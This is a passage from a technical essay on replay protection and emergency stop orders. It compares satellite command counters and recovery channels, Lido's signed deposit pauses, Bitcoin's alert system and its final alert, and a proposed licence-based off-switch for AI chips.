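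No. 22.1 does not specify who may send the command or how the satellite should check it. This matters because a replayed cut-off order can interrupt a service and also silence the transmitter that reports the satellite's condition. The operators then have to send the order to resume without seeing whether the satellite accepts it, which engineers call blind commanding.

Bader (2024), of Airbus Defence and Space, reports that many satellites in operation have no cryptographic protection on their command link. These satellites do not check that a command is authentic or fresh, so a recorded command can work for the rest of the satellite's life.

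### A number in every command

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies agree on common standards, published a security standard for radio links in 2015. According to CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft of the second edition, the ground station adds one to a sequence number for each frame, or block of data, that it sends. A MAC protects the number. If L is the last number the satellite accepted and w is the size of its acceptance window, it accepts a frame with a valid MAC and number c when

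L < c ≤ L + w,

and then sets L to c. *spacedls*, an open-source implementation, refuses frames on the same two grounds: a number that is not above the stored one, or one beyond the window.

The upper limit prevents a single faulty frame from the ground from pushing L so high that the satellite rejects all later commands. It does little against forgers, who cannot compute the MAC anyway. However, too many lost frames in a row also lock out the operators. Suppose L is 5,000 and w is 100, and the ground sends 120 commands to a tumbling satellite that receives none of them. The next command carries 5,121, and the satellite rejects it even if reception is now perfect. Sending one command many times as an identical frame is safer, because the satellite carries out the first copy it receives and rejects the rest, and the ground's count rises by only one.

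Frames can also arrive out of order. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024), a report on the reasoning behind the standard, describes two ways of sending commands. One resends lost frames until the satellite confirms them, and the other, an expedited service, does not. A resent frame keeps its old sequence number, so if an expedited frame arrives first, the satellite refuses the older one as a replay. Suppose the ground is still resending a resume order numbered 57 when an operator sends an expedited stop numbered 58. Once the stop arrives, the satellite will refuse the resume order, as the operator wants. But an expedited routine command numbered 58 would also make the satellite refuse a stop numbered 57 that was still being resent. CCSDS advises against mixing the two services on one channel while frames are waiting for confirmation.

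It also rejects a common defence against guessing, in which a receiver stops listening after several invalid MACs, because this could lock out the genuine operators. Its baseline design uses a 128-bit MAC instead, which is too long to guess.

Operators can check and correct the counter from the ground. In 2020 CCSDS added Extended Procedures for monitoring and controlling the on-board counter, along with a security report that the satellite inserts into its telemetry, the data it sends down. If the report shows that L is still 5,000, the operators can bring the ground and on-board counts back within the window. During blind commanding they receive no telemetry, so they can't read the report.

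Like other counters, this one doesn't prevent delay attacks, which are easiest on the last command before a satellite passes out of range. ESA's *Anti-replay protection mechanisms* (2023) lists timestamps as well as sequence numbers, but a timestamp helps only if the satellite's clock also survives a restart.

### What a restart does to the counter

When a satellite's computer restarts after a power failure or a fault, it loses whatever it held only in working memory. *Convergence of IPsec in presence of resets* (Huang, Gouda and Elnozahy, 2006) analyses the same problem for IPsec, a standard that protects internet traffic between two computers using numbered messages.

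If a receiver's counter restarts at zero, the receiver accepts old recordings. If a sender loses its count, the receiver refuses its genuine messages. If both restart, an attacker can replay one old message with a high number. The receiver then raises L to that number and refuses any new messages from the sender with lower numbers.

IPsec has no upper limit on how far a number may jump ahead, so after a restart at zero the first genuine message brings L back up and ends the danger of replay. If a satellite with an upper limit of w = 100 restarted at zero when the ground's count was 5,001, it would both accept recordings of commands 1 to 100 and refuse the genuine command.

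A value that is too high causes only false rejection, but the rejection can last. The baseline counter has 32 bits, so if radiation flipped the highest bit from 0 to 1, L would rise by about 2.1 billion. The satellite would then refuse every command until the operators learned the new value or used another way to command it.

IPsec's designers suggested discarding the keys after a restart and agreeing on new ones, so that the receiver rejects any message recorded earlier. Trains under the European system do this each time they reconnect. Huang and colleagues consider it a lot of work for a computer with many connections. A satellite may have no trusted channel left for agreeing on new keys.

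### Saving the number and jumping ahead

Alternatively, the receiver can periodically save the counter in permanent memory. After a restart, it loads the saved number and adds a margin large enough to pass every number it might have accepted since saving it. If it saves after every K messages, the margin is 2K.

K depends on how long a save takes. On the computer they measured, writing to disk took 100 microseconds and sending a message took 4, so 25 messages could pass during one save, and K must be at least 25. The margin has to be twice K because the receiver may crash in the middle of a save. Suppose it crashes at message 118, before it has finished saving number 100. When it restarts, it reads 75 from memory. Adding only 25 would restart it at 100, so recordings of 101 to 118 would work again. Adding 50 gives 125, which is high enough.

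The receiver also has to save the new, higher number before it accepts any command. Otherwise a second crash could send it back to the old one.

In the ordinary case the save has finished, and the receiver restarts at 100 + 50 = 150, so it rejects any replayed message. It also rejects the next 32 genuine messages, numbers 119 to 150, because the last one it accepted was 118. The receiver loses the most messages, 50, when it crashes immediately after a save. No restart loses more than 2K messages, however long the connection has existed.

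This matters little for internet traffic, where 32 messages at 4 microseconds each take about an eighth of a millisecond. Satellite commands are far less frequent, and one of the 32 may be a stop order.

### If number 119 is a stop order

Suppose the operators find that their satellite is interfering with another one and send the cut-off order as number 119. The order is genuine, recent and correctly authenticated, but the satellite rejects it because 119 is below 150. Resending the identical frame is the right approach when frames get lost, but it will never work here. If the operators instead raise the number by one on each attempt, the 33rd attempt, number 151, works. With a five-second wait for each reply, that takes 160 seconds, about a quarter of the ten minutes or so for which a satellite in low orbit is typically within range of a ground station.

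The receiver can avoid this by treating stops differently. It knows that it must refuse numbers up to 100, and that numbers above 150 are new. In between it cannot tell a used number from an unused one, and this is the kind of real doubt in which obeying a stop is usually the cheaper mistake:

| Number on the order | What the saved value shows | Resume or ordinary command | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
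| Up to 100 | Too old | Refuse | Refuse |
| 101 to 150 | Possibly used | Refuse | Obey once, leave L unchanged |
| Above 150 | New | Accept | Accept |

To obey each stop from the middle range only once, the receiver must keep a list of those it has obeyed. Otherwise, an attacker could replay the same one repeatedly. After the receiver accepts its first number above 150, it no longer obeys stops from that range. Until then, someone who recorded a stop numbered between 101 and 118 can replay it to cause one needless halt. A needless halt matters little for a crane but more for a satellite that loses its telemetry, so a designer might apply this rule only where the satellite can switch its transmitter back on automatically after a set time.

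The sender can also avoid the gap without any change to the table. When the satellite accepts a command, its saved number is no higher than that command's number, so one restart leaves L at most 50 above the last number sent. A stop numbered 51 higher than the last command is therefore above L. In the example, the stop would carry 118 + 51 = 169, which is above 150. A second restart before the satellite accepts another command adds 50 more, because the satellite has saved the raised number. L would then be 200, and the satellite would refuse 169. To allow for r restarts in a row, the ground has to jump by 50r + 1. If no restart has happened, the stop is 50r + 1 ahead of L, so the window must be at least that wide, plus an allowance for lost frames. The ground can then number every stop this way without knowing whether the satellite has restarted, as long as there are no more than r restarts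 between accepted commands. The jump also invalidates every earlier command that an attacker may be holding back, including resume orders.

Such a jump breaks an assumption in the method of Huang and colleagues, because their margin covers only numbers that rise by one. Suppose the satellite had not restarted and its saved number was still 100. If it accepted the stop numbered 169 and crashed before saving that number, it would restart at 150 and accept the recorded stop again, along with any command that followed it. It should therefore carry out the stop and then save the number before accepting another command.

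A satellite that receives a few commands a second could save every number this way, and the gap would disappear. Saving at intervals makes sense for computers that handle a message every few microseconds. On a satellite, the main argument for saving at intervals is that some kinds of permanent memory wear out with repeated writing.

Operators can also ask the satellite for its current counter value. Huang and colleagues propose that a restarted computer send its partner an authenticated message carrying its own new, higher number, which the partner checks like any other. They warn against a message that announces a reset and returns both sides to 1, because an attacker could replay it at any time. A satellite can report in its telemetry that L is 150, and the ground then numbers its stop order 151. This works only while the transmitter is on, so operators would do well to read the counter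 before they send the cut-off order, because they will need the number for the order that turns the transmitter back on.

### A separate channel for recovery

If the counts still fail to match, the operators need another way to send commands that the satellite will accept. A telecommand standard that the European Space Agency (ESA) issued in 1992 provides one. The MA28140, a chip that implements the standard, keeps three counters, called principal, auxiliary and recovery, and every command specifies which one it uses. According to *MA28140*, the chip's data sheet, the satellite accepts a command only if its number equals the stored one, and then adds one to the counter. There is no window of acceptable numbers, so if the ground wrongly counts even one command as received, the two counts no longer match.

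The chip also has two keys. Operators can replace the key for normal commands during flight. The other key is for start-up and emergencies, and it stays the same for the whole mission because its memory cannot change. After a restart, operators can select this fixed key and send a command, numbered from the recovery counter, that sets the principal counter to a new value. *MA28140* describes this operation in detail.

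The recovery counter must survive a loss of power. If the satellite keeps it in the chip's external working memory, Dynex's *MA28140* requires that memory to be non-volatile. This is essential because operators can load a new key to make recordings of normal commands useless, but they can't do this for recovery commands, whose key is fixed. If the recovery counter went back to a known value after each power failure, an attacker could replay an old order that lowers the principal counter, and recorded commands would work again, as on the cars vulnerable to RollBack.

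Only eight bits of the recovery counter change, so it has 256 values. If it starts over after the last one, a recording of the tenth recovery command would pass as the 266th. Operators who use the channel a few times in a mission will never send that many commands, but those who use it for routine work might.

According to Koller and Fischer's *Spacecraft operations with a security aspect*, ESA first authenticated commands to its own satellites with the Sentinel Earth observation series. The Sentinels use a 30-bit counter with a sliding window, and their designers worried as much about locking out the operators as about attackers. Because cosmic radiation can flip bits in the memory that holds the keys, each satellite carries two independent security units with separate keys, and a recovery key in permanent memory.

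CCSDS now recommends a recovery channel for three emergencies: blind commanding, corrupted keys and a lost counter. Operators should never use it for regular work, and its keys and counter should be stored in memory that survives power failures and operating errors. Rare use also makes it easy to keep the counter synchronized between the ground and the spacecraft, since it changes only a few times in ten years. Nobody should be able to erase, reload or revoke the keys. This protects operators from their own mistakes, but it also prevents them from revoking a recovery key that an attacker has obtained.

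The cut-off order is a good candidate for a channel of this kind. A fixed code wired directly to the transmitter would satisfy the advice that the cut-off should work independently of other systems, but anyone who recorded the code once could replay it to silence the satellite whenever it passed overhead. A separate key with its own permanent counter would keep the cut-off independent and prevent replay.

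### Switching the protection off

CCSDS reports that spaceflight projects often ask for a "Clear Mode", in which the satellite skips the security checks and obeys unprotected commands. The authentication unit designed in ESA's *AUIP* offers a choice of secure or clear mode. CCSDS does not recommend Clear Mode but accepts that it may be justified for a civilian mission where losing the satellite through a failed command link is a greater risk than an attack. Either a command from the ground or the satellite's own fault-handling system can switch the mode on.

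The Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation, advises against any mode that disables cryptography on the command link. It also warns in *Protect Authenticators* that a satellite in safe mode, which runs only essential functions, may have many protections off and accept commands it would normally refuse. An attacker could then write new orders, as with the unauthenticated emergency stops for trains.

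The automatic trigger is the weakest part of the design. If a satellite enters Clear Mode after a long period without a valid command, an attacker could jam the link until it does, then send their own commands. CCSDS prefers that commanded changes into and out of the mode go through a separate authenticated channel, but that doesn't protect against an automatic change, which requires no command.

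A recovery channel covers lost counters and corrupted keys without this risk. Clear Mode adds protection only against a failure of the security unit, and the Sentinels carry a second unit for that case. The case for Clear Mode is stronger on a small satellite with a single unit, but a lost counter alone does not justify it. The satellite could keep checking the MAC and suspend only the counter check, for a few minutes and for a short list of commands that restore the counter. An attacker could then replay only the recovery commands they had recorded.

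## Blockchain pause and alert messages: signed orders that expire

A satellite can lose its command counter in a restart, but a program stored on a blockchain keeps its data. A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers copy and extend one block of transactions at a time. Ethereum's ledger also holds programs, called smart contracts, which every computer runs with the same result. Some of these contracts act on signed stop orders, and because their rules are public, anyone can work out which old orders they would accept.

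### A pause that names a block

Lido collects ether, Ethereum's currency, from its users and deposits it in lots of 32 for validators, the computers that keep Ethereum running and earn a return for doing so. Outside companies called node operators run the validators. Until 2021, a node operator could steal a deposit by paying in 1 ether for a validator, with its own withdrawal address, just before Lido paid in 32 ether for the same validator. Ethereum keeps the first address, so the operator would control all 33 ether. Lido's DAO, the token holders who govern the service by voting, approved a protection against this on 27 October 2021 (Lido, 2021).

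The protection depends on a committee of six guardians, made up of five node operators and Lido's own developers. According to Lido's *Deposit Security Committee manual*, a deposit needs four guardians' signatures, but a single guardian can pause all deposits, so one honest guardian can block deposits even if the other five approve them.

Lido's *DepositSecurityModule*, the documentation of the contract, describes the pause message as a fixed prefix followed by n, the number of the block at which the guardian saw the malicious deposit. Let b be the current block and W the length of the acceptance window in blocks. The contract pauses deposits when the signature is a guardian's and

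b − n ≤ W.

Anyone who holds the message may submit it. A guardian can also call the pause function directly, in which case the contract ignores the signature but still checks n. The guardians' software both sends out the message and calls the function, so if an attacker blocks a guardian's transaction, anyone else who has received the message can still submit it to trigger the pause.

Only the contract's owner can unpause. The documentation does not name the owner, but it is presumably the DAO, whose votes control the contract's other settings.

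The current version of the contract, v5, adds the guardian's address to the message. That address belongs to the guardian's own small contract, which records the key that may sign for it. A signature is valid only while that key is active, so replacing the key invalidates every pause message signed with the old one, including genuine messages that nobody has submitted yet.

### Block height instead of a clock

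Each block's number is one higher than the last, so b − n is the message's age in blocks. The contract does not need a clock or a time server, and all the computers agree on b. The guardian needs only an up-to-date copy of the ledger. If its copy is 50 blocks behind, the message it signs expires 50 blocks early, or about ten minutes.

The documentation does not give the length of W, which the owner can change and anyone can read from the contract. An unconfirmed figure is 6,646 blocks. That is about 22 hours at the rate given in MixBytes' *Ethereum Liquid Staking*, about one block every 12 seconds. At 13 seconds a block, roughly Ethereum's pace in 2021, it is almost exactly 24 hours. If the figure is right, W was probably meant to last one day and became about two hours shorter in 2022, when Ethereum changed how it produces blocks.

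That drift does little harm, because deposits also need blocks. If Ethereum produced no blocks for an hour, the pause order would get no closer to expiring, but nobody could make a deposit either.

A bigger gap is that whoever assembles the blocks can leave out the pause order. Lido therefore spaces deposits out, and its manual gives the example of at most 150 deposits per batch, with 150 blocks between batches. A dishonest majority could steal up to 4,800 ether in one batch, but would then have to keep the pause order out of every block for half an hour before the next. A pause order valid for one hour would stop that second batch as well as one valid for 22 hours.

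The contract's other messages are valid for much shorter periods. A permission to deposit includes a fingerprint of all deposits anyone has made on Ethereum, and the contract rejects the permission once that fingerprint changes. MixBytes puts the chance of a change at about 25% per block. Guardians can also withdraw approval of specific validator keys with a message that includes the hash of a recent block. Contracts can look up hashes only for the last 256 blocks, so the message expires when its block is older than that.

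| Message | Signatures needed | How long it typically stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a deposit | 4 of 6 | About 4 blocks, or 48 seconds |
| Withdraw approval of keys | 1 | At most 256 blocks, or 51 minutes |
| Pause all deposits | 1 | 6,646 blocks, or 22 hours, if the figure is right |

If a permission expires too early, the signers only have to sign again, so the strict rule suits permissions and the looser rule suits stop orders.

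A guardian can also write a future block number into a pause message. In current versions of Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, a call fails if subtracting unsigned numbers would give a result below zero. The contract would therefore refuse the message until the chain reached block n, then accept it for the next W blocks. A departing guardian could leave many such messages behind, but they stop working once the owner removes the guardian from the list.

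### Replaying a pause after an unpause

Lido says that guardians sign the block number to prevent replay, but an expiry only limits replay. The message contains no one-time number, and the documented conditions include no check for earlier use. Suppose a guardian signs a pause at block 1,000, somebody submits it, and the owner unpauses at block 3,000. At block 3,001, a stranger can submit the same message and stop deposits again, because the signature is still valid and the message, at 2,001 blocks old, has not expired. The stranger can repeat this after every unpause until block 7,646.

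The stranger can get the message without intercepting it, because the guardian broadcast it and the first submission is on the public ledger. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions so that none can run twice, but the stranger can put the old message inside a new transaction.

The attack is unlikely to work in practice because unpausing is slow. Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* reports that the DAO agreed to extend its on-chain votes from three days to five. If unpausing takes such a vote, the message that caused the pause will have expired about four days before the vote ends. Only messages guardians signed in the last 22 hours would still work. This may be why nobody has added a one-time number, although Lido explains only why the message expires, not why W is the length it is. If Lido let a small committee unpause within an hour, the replay would become practical.

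Allowing a message to be submitted twice is also useful. Suppose deposits are already paused and a guardian detects a different attack on the last day of the vote. The guardian's new pause message has no effect because the contract is already paused. The owner's unpause doesn't specify which pause it ends, so it lifts the stop despite the new attack. Anyone can then resubmit the second message to pause deposits again. This would fail if the contract rejected used messages.

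Rejecting used messages would not stop the stranger either. In an emergency all six guardians are supposed to send a pause, but only the first changes anything. If the other five have not been submitted, they are still unused, and the stranger could submit one after the contract is unpaused. It would be better for the contract to count its unpauses and require each pause to include the current count. Every unpause would then cancel all earlier pauses, and a guardian who still had reason to pause could sign again within seconds.

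Lido's staking module, a separate contract, already keeps a similar counter for changes to the validators' keys, and the deposit security contract checks that messages about deposits and keys match it. Using that counter for pauses would be a mistake, because the pause is meant to stop a node operator, and node operators can presumably raise the counter by submitting new keys. A count of unpauses would avoid this problem, since only the owner could raise it.

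Optimism, which runs another network built on Ethereum, lists among the requirements of a proposed signed pause that authorizations "must not be replayable".

A needless pause at Lido delays deposits but loses no money. While Lido was building the protection in 2021, more than 30,000 ether remained undeposited, less than 3% of its holdings according to Lido's *LIP-5*.

### When the right to pause expires

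For some of its other contracts, Lido uses a GateSeal, a contract that lets a designated account pause a set of them at once for a limited time. A GateSeal can be used only once, and it expires within a year even if nobody uses it. The pause lasts one day longer than twice the DAO's reaction time, or 11 days with five-day votes.

A single-use button prevents replay completely, but it can also block a genuine stop. Goverland points out that once a committee uses a GateSeal on one contract, it can no longer pause the others that GateSeal covers, and that every renewal takes a DAO vote. If the DAO forgot to renew a GateSeal, the committee could not use it in the next emergency. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the successor, a contract that does not expire, though each pause still ends automatically.

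### Bitcoin's alert messages

In August 2010 someone used a programming error to create billions of bitcoins. About a week later Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, introduced signed alerts that spread from computer to computer. At first only Nakamoto held the signing key. An alert displayed a warning and could also put a node, a computer running the Bitcoin software, into "safe mode". In that mode the node kept producing blocks, but six commands for sending bitcoins and checking receipts returned errors, so automated websites stopped trading.

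Users objected in *Development of alert system*, the forum thread where Nakamoto announced the plan. One asked what would happen if a government arrested Nakamoto and took the key, and another called the alert system a remote kill switch. Nakamoto replied that some unexpected downtime was better than "a thief draining all your inventory", and said owners could turn safe mode off. Version 0.3.19 removed safe mode in December 2010, before anyone had sent an alert. Later alerts only displayed a warning, though some businesses probably set their own systems to shut down when one appeared.

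Each alert carried an identifier, an expiry time, the range of software versions it applied to, and the alerts it cancelled. The sender could cancel every alert up to a certain identifier, or list identifiers one by one. While an alert was in effect, nodes sent it over every new connection, so receiving the same alert again was normal.

The weak point was cancellation. In the copy of the code used by Bitcoin ABC, the software of a Bitcoin offshoot, an alert cancels others only until it expires itself (*alert.cpp*). Suppose alert 50 is valid for a year, and alert 51 cancels it but is valid for only a month. In the third month anyone who kept alert 50 can send it again, and nodes will accept it. The sender can avoid this by making the cancelling alert last at least as long as the one it cancels.

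Restarts caused a similar problem, because nodes kept alerts only in memory (laanwj, *Bitcoin send alert code*). A restarted node forgot which alerts had been cancelled, but honest nodes soon sent it the newer alert again. Alerts could also stay on the screen after they expired. In *Alerts are not removed from the Bitcoin-Qt GUI after they have expired*, patrikr (2013) reported a warning that was still showing more than 12 hours after its expiry. In the code, a node deletes expired alerts only when it processes a new one.

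An alert could also be replayed on a different network. Bitcoin's test network at first used the same alert key as the real one, so anyone could have copied a test alert and broadcast it to real users. The developer Gavin Andresen gave the test network its own key in *Separate alert key for testnet* (2012). Lido likewise tells its guardians to use different accounts on its test network.

### The final alert

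Andresen had also prepared for the theft of the key by adding a special alert in *Alert fix* (2012). Its identifier is 2,147,483,647, the highest value the field can hold. It cancels every alert with a lower number, applies to all versions and always displays "URGENT: Alert key compromised, upgrade required". Nodes ignore any alert with that identifier whose main fields differ, so a thief cannot use the highest number to tell users that nothing is wrong.

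The final alert has the highest number, so it should block every later alert. A forged train stop order that did the same to later orders would be dangerous. A thief with the key could also send the final alert, but its warning that the key was compromised would then be true.

Bitcoin developers decided in 2016 to send the final alert. In *Completing the retirement of the alert system* (2016), a mailing-list thread, Gregory Maxwell argued that the key had probably leaked. A developer had given a copy to the exchange Mt. Gox, which hackers later broke into, and the Japanese police had taken equipment from its chief executive. Nobody could tell which keyholder had signed an alert, so a thief could also have damaged someone else's reputation.

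An announcement went out in November 2016, and the final alert followed on 19 January 2017. Maxwell planned to publish the private key afterwards so that nobody would trust its signatures. He said the developers should wait months before doing so, because a node that was offline during the final alert might otherwise receive a scammer's alert instead.

That problem persists because old nodes forget the final alert whenever they restart. Maxwell's *Send final alert message to older peers after connecting* (2017) solved it by building a copy of the alert into new versions of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, which send it to every old node they connect to. Nodes running these versions replay a recorded order indefinitely without holding the key, which is what the developers want for this order.

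### CVE-2016-10725: cancelling the final alert

An ordinary alert could cancel the final alert. *Alert Key and Alert System Vulnerabilities Disclosure*, which the developers published with the private key in July 2018, traces the flaw to the order of two steps. When an alert arrived, the node first deleted every stored alert that the new one cancelled, then checked whether any remaining alert cancelled the new one. Suppose the final alert is stored and an ordinary alert arrives that cancels all numbers up to 2,147,483,647. The node deletes the final alert, finds no remaining alert that cancels the new one, and accepts it.

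NIST's *CVE-2016-10725 Detail* describes this as an ordinary alert that can "block" the final one. In the code, however, the node wrongly accepts an ordinary alert, which erases the final one. If a newer node then resends the final alert, the affected node accepts it and erases the ordinary one, so it keeps whichever arrived last.

achow101, a Bitcoin developer, published a patch for other currencies that still used the system. It checks first whether a stored alert cancels the new one, and accepts nothing more once a final alert is stored. This closes the published hole, but by the code it opens the opposite one. If the ordinary alert arrives first, it counts as cancelling the final alert, which the node then refuses:

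| Order of arrival | Original code | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Final alert, then an ordinary alert that cancels all numbers | The ordinary alert erases the final one | The node refuses the ordinary alert |
| The same ordinary alert, then the final alert | The final alert erases the ordinary one | The node refuses the final alert |

In the case at the bottom right, a node wrongly rejects a genuine final alert until the ordinary alert expires, on a date chosen by the ordinary alert's sender. To handle both cases, a node would have to recognise a final alert and accept it before checking any cancellations.

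The attacker needs the private key for all of this, but by July 2018 the key was public. The developers had planned to publish it in May 2017 but delayed because this and related flaws let an attacker crash a node by sending alerts until it ran out of memory. By the time they published it, fewer than 4% of Bitcoin nodes were vulnerable.

### A lapsing pause and a lasting alert

The final alert needs no freshness check because a leaked key stays leaked. A guardian signs Lido's pause message to report an attack at a particular block, and the report is no longer a reason to halt once someone has dealt with the attack. An expiry therefore suits the message, and a guardian who still sees a problem can sign again.

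The two orders also differ in whether a mistake can be undone. If a guardian pauses deposits by accident, the owner can reverse it. Bitcoin's developers designed the final alert so that no later message could reverse it, which was safe only because they had already removed the alert system from new software. An irreversible order works for retiring a key or a product, but as an ordinary emergency stop it would halt the service permanently. The sender also has to get such an order right before sending it, because the flaw in how nodes handle it remains on every old node whose owner never upgrades.

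The final alert expires on 19 January 2038, because its expiry field must hold 2,147,483,647, which Bitcoin reads as seconds since the start of 1970. Any node still running the old code will then drop the final alert and again accept ordinary alerts signed by anyone who has looked up the key.

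## AI chips: permission to run tied to a random number

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models, and the United States restricts their export, especially to China. A stop order such as a Bitcoin alert or a Lido pause takes effect only where it is received. A smuggled chip may be in a shielded building with no network connection, and the smuggler would never pass the order on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip that halts unless it keeps receiving new permission to run.

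Cranes and trains can use a dead-man's switch as a backup for a stop order. Petrie's design uses one instead of a stop order, so the authority halts a chip by no longer sending it anything. The stated reason is that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are physically shielded, offline and in unknown places.

### How a licence unlocks a block

The chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one does a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps a count called its usage allowance. It works like this:

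1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls doesn't run.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random nonce and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser is, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries with an agreement.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry, and checks that the licence is for its current nonce. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
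5. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the block halts its logic again.

The likely attacker here is the chip's owner, who carries the nonces out and the licences back, rather than a stranger listening in as in the earlier cases. The design therefore treats everything outside the block as untrusted, and an owner who copies or alters a licence gains nothing.

The large number of blocks protects against tampering, because an attacker who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a single chip in a laboratory wouldn't defeat the system.

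The same redundancy makes false rejection more likely, because one faulty block can spoil the whole computation. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that locks it, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one locked block. Petrie expects chipmakers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits.

### The chance that an old licence fits

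An old licence works again only if a block happens to generate the same nonce a second time. Petrie estimates the number of earlier licences from 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences a day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10^12

The paper gives this product as 36 × 10^12, which is ten times too high. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches one from an earlier licence is about 10^-26, not 10^-25 as the paper states. The lower figure strengthens Petrie's conclusion that the risk is negligible.

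That is the chance for one nonce, and an attacker could generate many. But even if all billion blocks produced a million nonces a second, the first match would take about 3,000 years on average. That match would unlock one block for the length of one licence.

The calculation assumes that the nonces are random. If an attacker with physical access could disturb the generators so that only 42 of the 128 bits still varied, there would be about 4.4 trillion possible nonces, and the 3.65 trillion old licences would cover more than half of them. An owner with only one chip's 3.65 million licences would have to reduce the variation to about 22 bits for the same coverage. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness, so that an attacker would have to disturb them all.

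### Blocks with a counter, and blocks with no cryptography

Since it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound, Petrie suggests adding some blocks that don't use one. Each of these blocks builds its nonce from its own identifier and a count of the licences it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, a kind of memory that a circuit can write once and never erase. The count therefore survives a loss of power, and nobody can turn it back the way RollBack did with the cars' counters.

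This variant assumes that nobody can prevent the block from writing. Petrie notes that the high voltage needed to write comes from outside the block, where an attacker might cut it off. If the block then accepted licence 41 without recording it, the next nonce would be the same and licence 41 would work again. The block should therefore confirm that the write succeeded before it adds to the allowance.

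A count is also predictable, so an owner can request licences for the next three nonces in advance. The authoriser therefore has to track how many licences it has signed for each block. Random nonces prevent owners from requesting licences ahead of time.

Petrie allots 2,000 antifuse bits to each block, enough for one licence a day for five years, with 175 bits left for restarts. That allows 35 restarts a year, since each one sets the allowance to zero and uses up another licence. At two licences a day, the rate in the collision estimate, the bits would run out in less than three years, and the block could then never accept another licence.

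Another variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, the nonce selects 50 of them, and the licence consists of those 50 bits. Replay matters differently here because each old licence reveals part of the secret. After 100 licences, an attacker may know half of it. Petrie calculates that guessing the other 25 bits of a typical licence would take 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one per second.

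This looks too optimistic if a restart or a wrong guess produces a new nonce, because some nonces select mostly known bits. The attacker has a 1/2 chance of knowing each bit and a further 1/4 chance of guessing it correctly, so each attempt succeeds with an average probability of (3/4)^50, or one in 1.8 million. With one-second delays for both the nonce and the check, success takes about six weeks on average. The licences for these blocks last a month, so guessing could keep a block running for much of the time. Petrie intends these blocks to supplement the other types in case somebody breaks the cryptography, and they shouldn't be the only type on a chip.

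### What a lost memory or a lost connection does

For a satellite, a restart could make old commands valid again. In Petrie's main design a restart erases the allowance and the block generates a new nonce, so the chip is halted and every earlier licence is useless. The errors fall on the opposite side from those of a machine that waits for a stop order:

| Event | Machine that runs until it receives a stop | Chip that runs only while licensed |
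|---|---|---|
| The receiver loses its memory | It may accept old orders | It halts until it gets a new licence |
| Someone replays an old message | An old resume may restart it | The old licence fails |
| Someone blocks all messages | It runs on through an emergency | It halts when the allowance runs out |
| Someone destroys the issuer's keys | Nobody can halt it remotely | Nobody can keep it running |

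The drawback, shown in the last two rows of the right-hand column, is that a network failure unrelated to any emergency eventually halts legitimate users. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for restoring the connection or finding another, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. The nonces for a whole chip total only about 10 kilobytes.

Lengthening a licence delays any stop by the same amount. Suppose each licence covers G days of full use and the owner renews when R days remain, so the allowance varies between R and R + G. The chip keeps running through any outage shorter than R, and it can run for up to R + G after the authoriser stops signing. With two licences a day and a reserve of two and a half days, it could run through outages of up to two and a half days but might take three days to halt. Smaller licences bring these two figures closer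 together but require more signing. At Petrie's rate of two licences a day for each of a billion blocks, the authoriser would already have to sign about 23,000 a second.

Three details can lengthen the delay. Petrie sets no age limit on a nonce, so an owner can collect the next licence early and hold it back, which adds another G. Petrie also describes no ceiling on the allowance, so an owner could build up months of permission unless the authoriser rations licences. Finally, the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A chip running at a tenth of its speed would take thirty days to use three days' worth, and an owner who expected a ban could leave chips switched on but idle to save the allowance.

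A regulator who needs to stop the chips before their licence expires can call the owner of a known data centre, who can switch them off. Expiry matters when the owner refuses or nobody knows where the chips are, and in those cases an outage harms nobody the regulator wants to protect. Long licences would make sense for owners who accept inspections, and short ones where smuggling is likely.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief who copied the key could sign unlimited licences, and since the public key is part of the circuit, nobody could replace it on chips already sold. Petrie suggests using a separate key for each batch of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. If three parties are each independently unreachable 1% of the time, a rule that needs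 all three fails about 3% of the time. A rule that needs any two fails about 0.03% of the time, and a thief would still have to steal two keys.

### The firmware version and its stored counter

New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had earlier described a version for existing chips, which a maker could install by updating the firmware, the software built into the chip. Each licence contains a chip's identifier, a number of clock cycles and a licence number. The chip checks the licence number with a monotonic counter. It records the number before adding the cycles, so if it crashes between the two steps, the owner loses the licence and can't reuse it. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

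The weak point is the memory where the chip stores the number. An owner can copy the contents of ordinary flash memory, use a licence, and then restore the old contents. Signing the record doesn't prevent this replay, because the old record still has a valid signature. The chip needs memory that can't be returned to an earlier state. Its fuses would work, but Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 licences over five years, each would have to cover about 18 days, so a stop could take that long. For chips without secure memory, Petrie's fallback was a request containing random data at every start, which became the main design in 2025.

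Random nonces also help prevent stockpiling. In the firmware version, an owner could save up numbered licences and use them in order after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. The proposed defence was to require chips to prove they had used their old licences before getting more.

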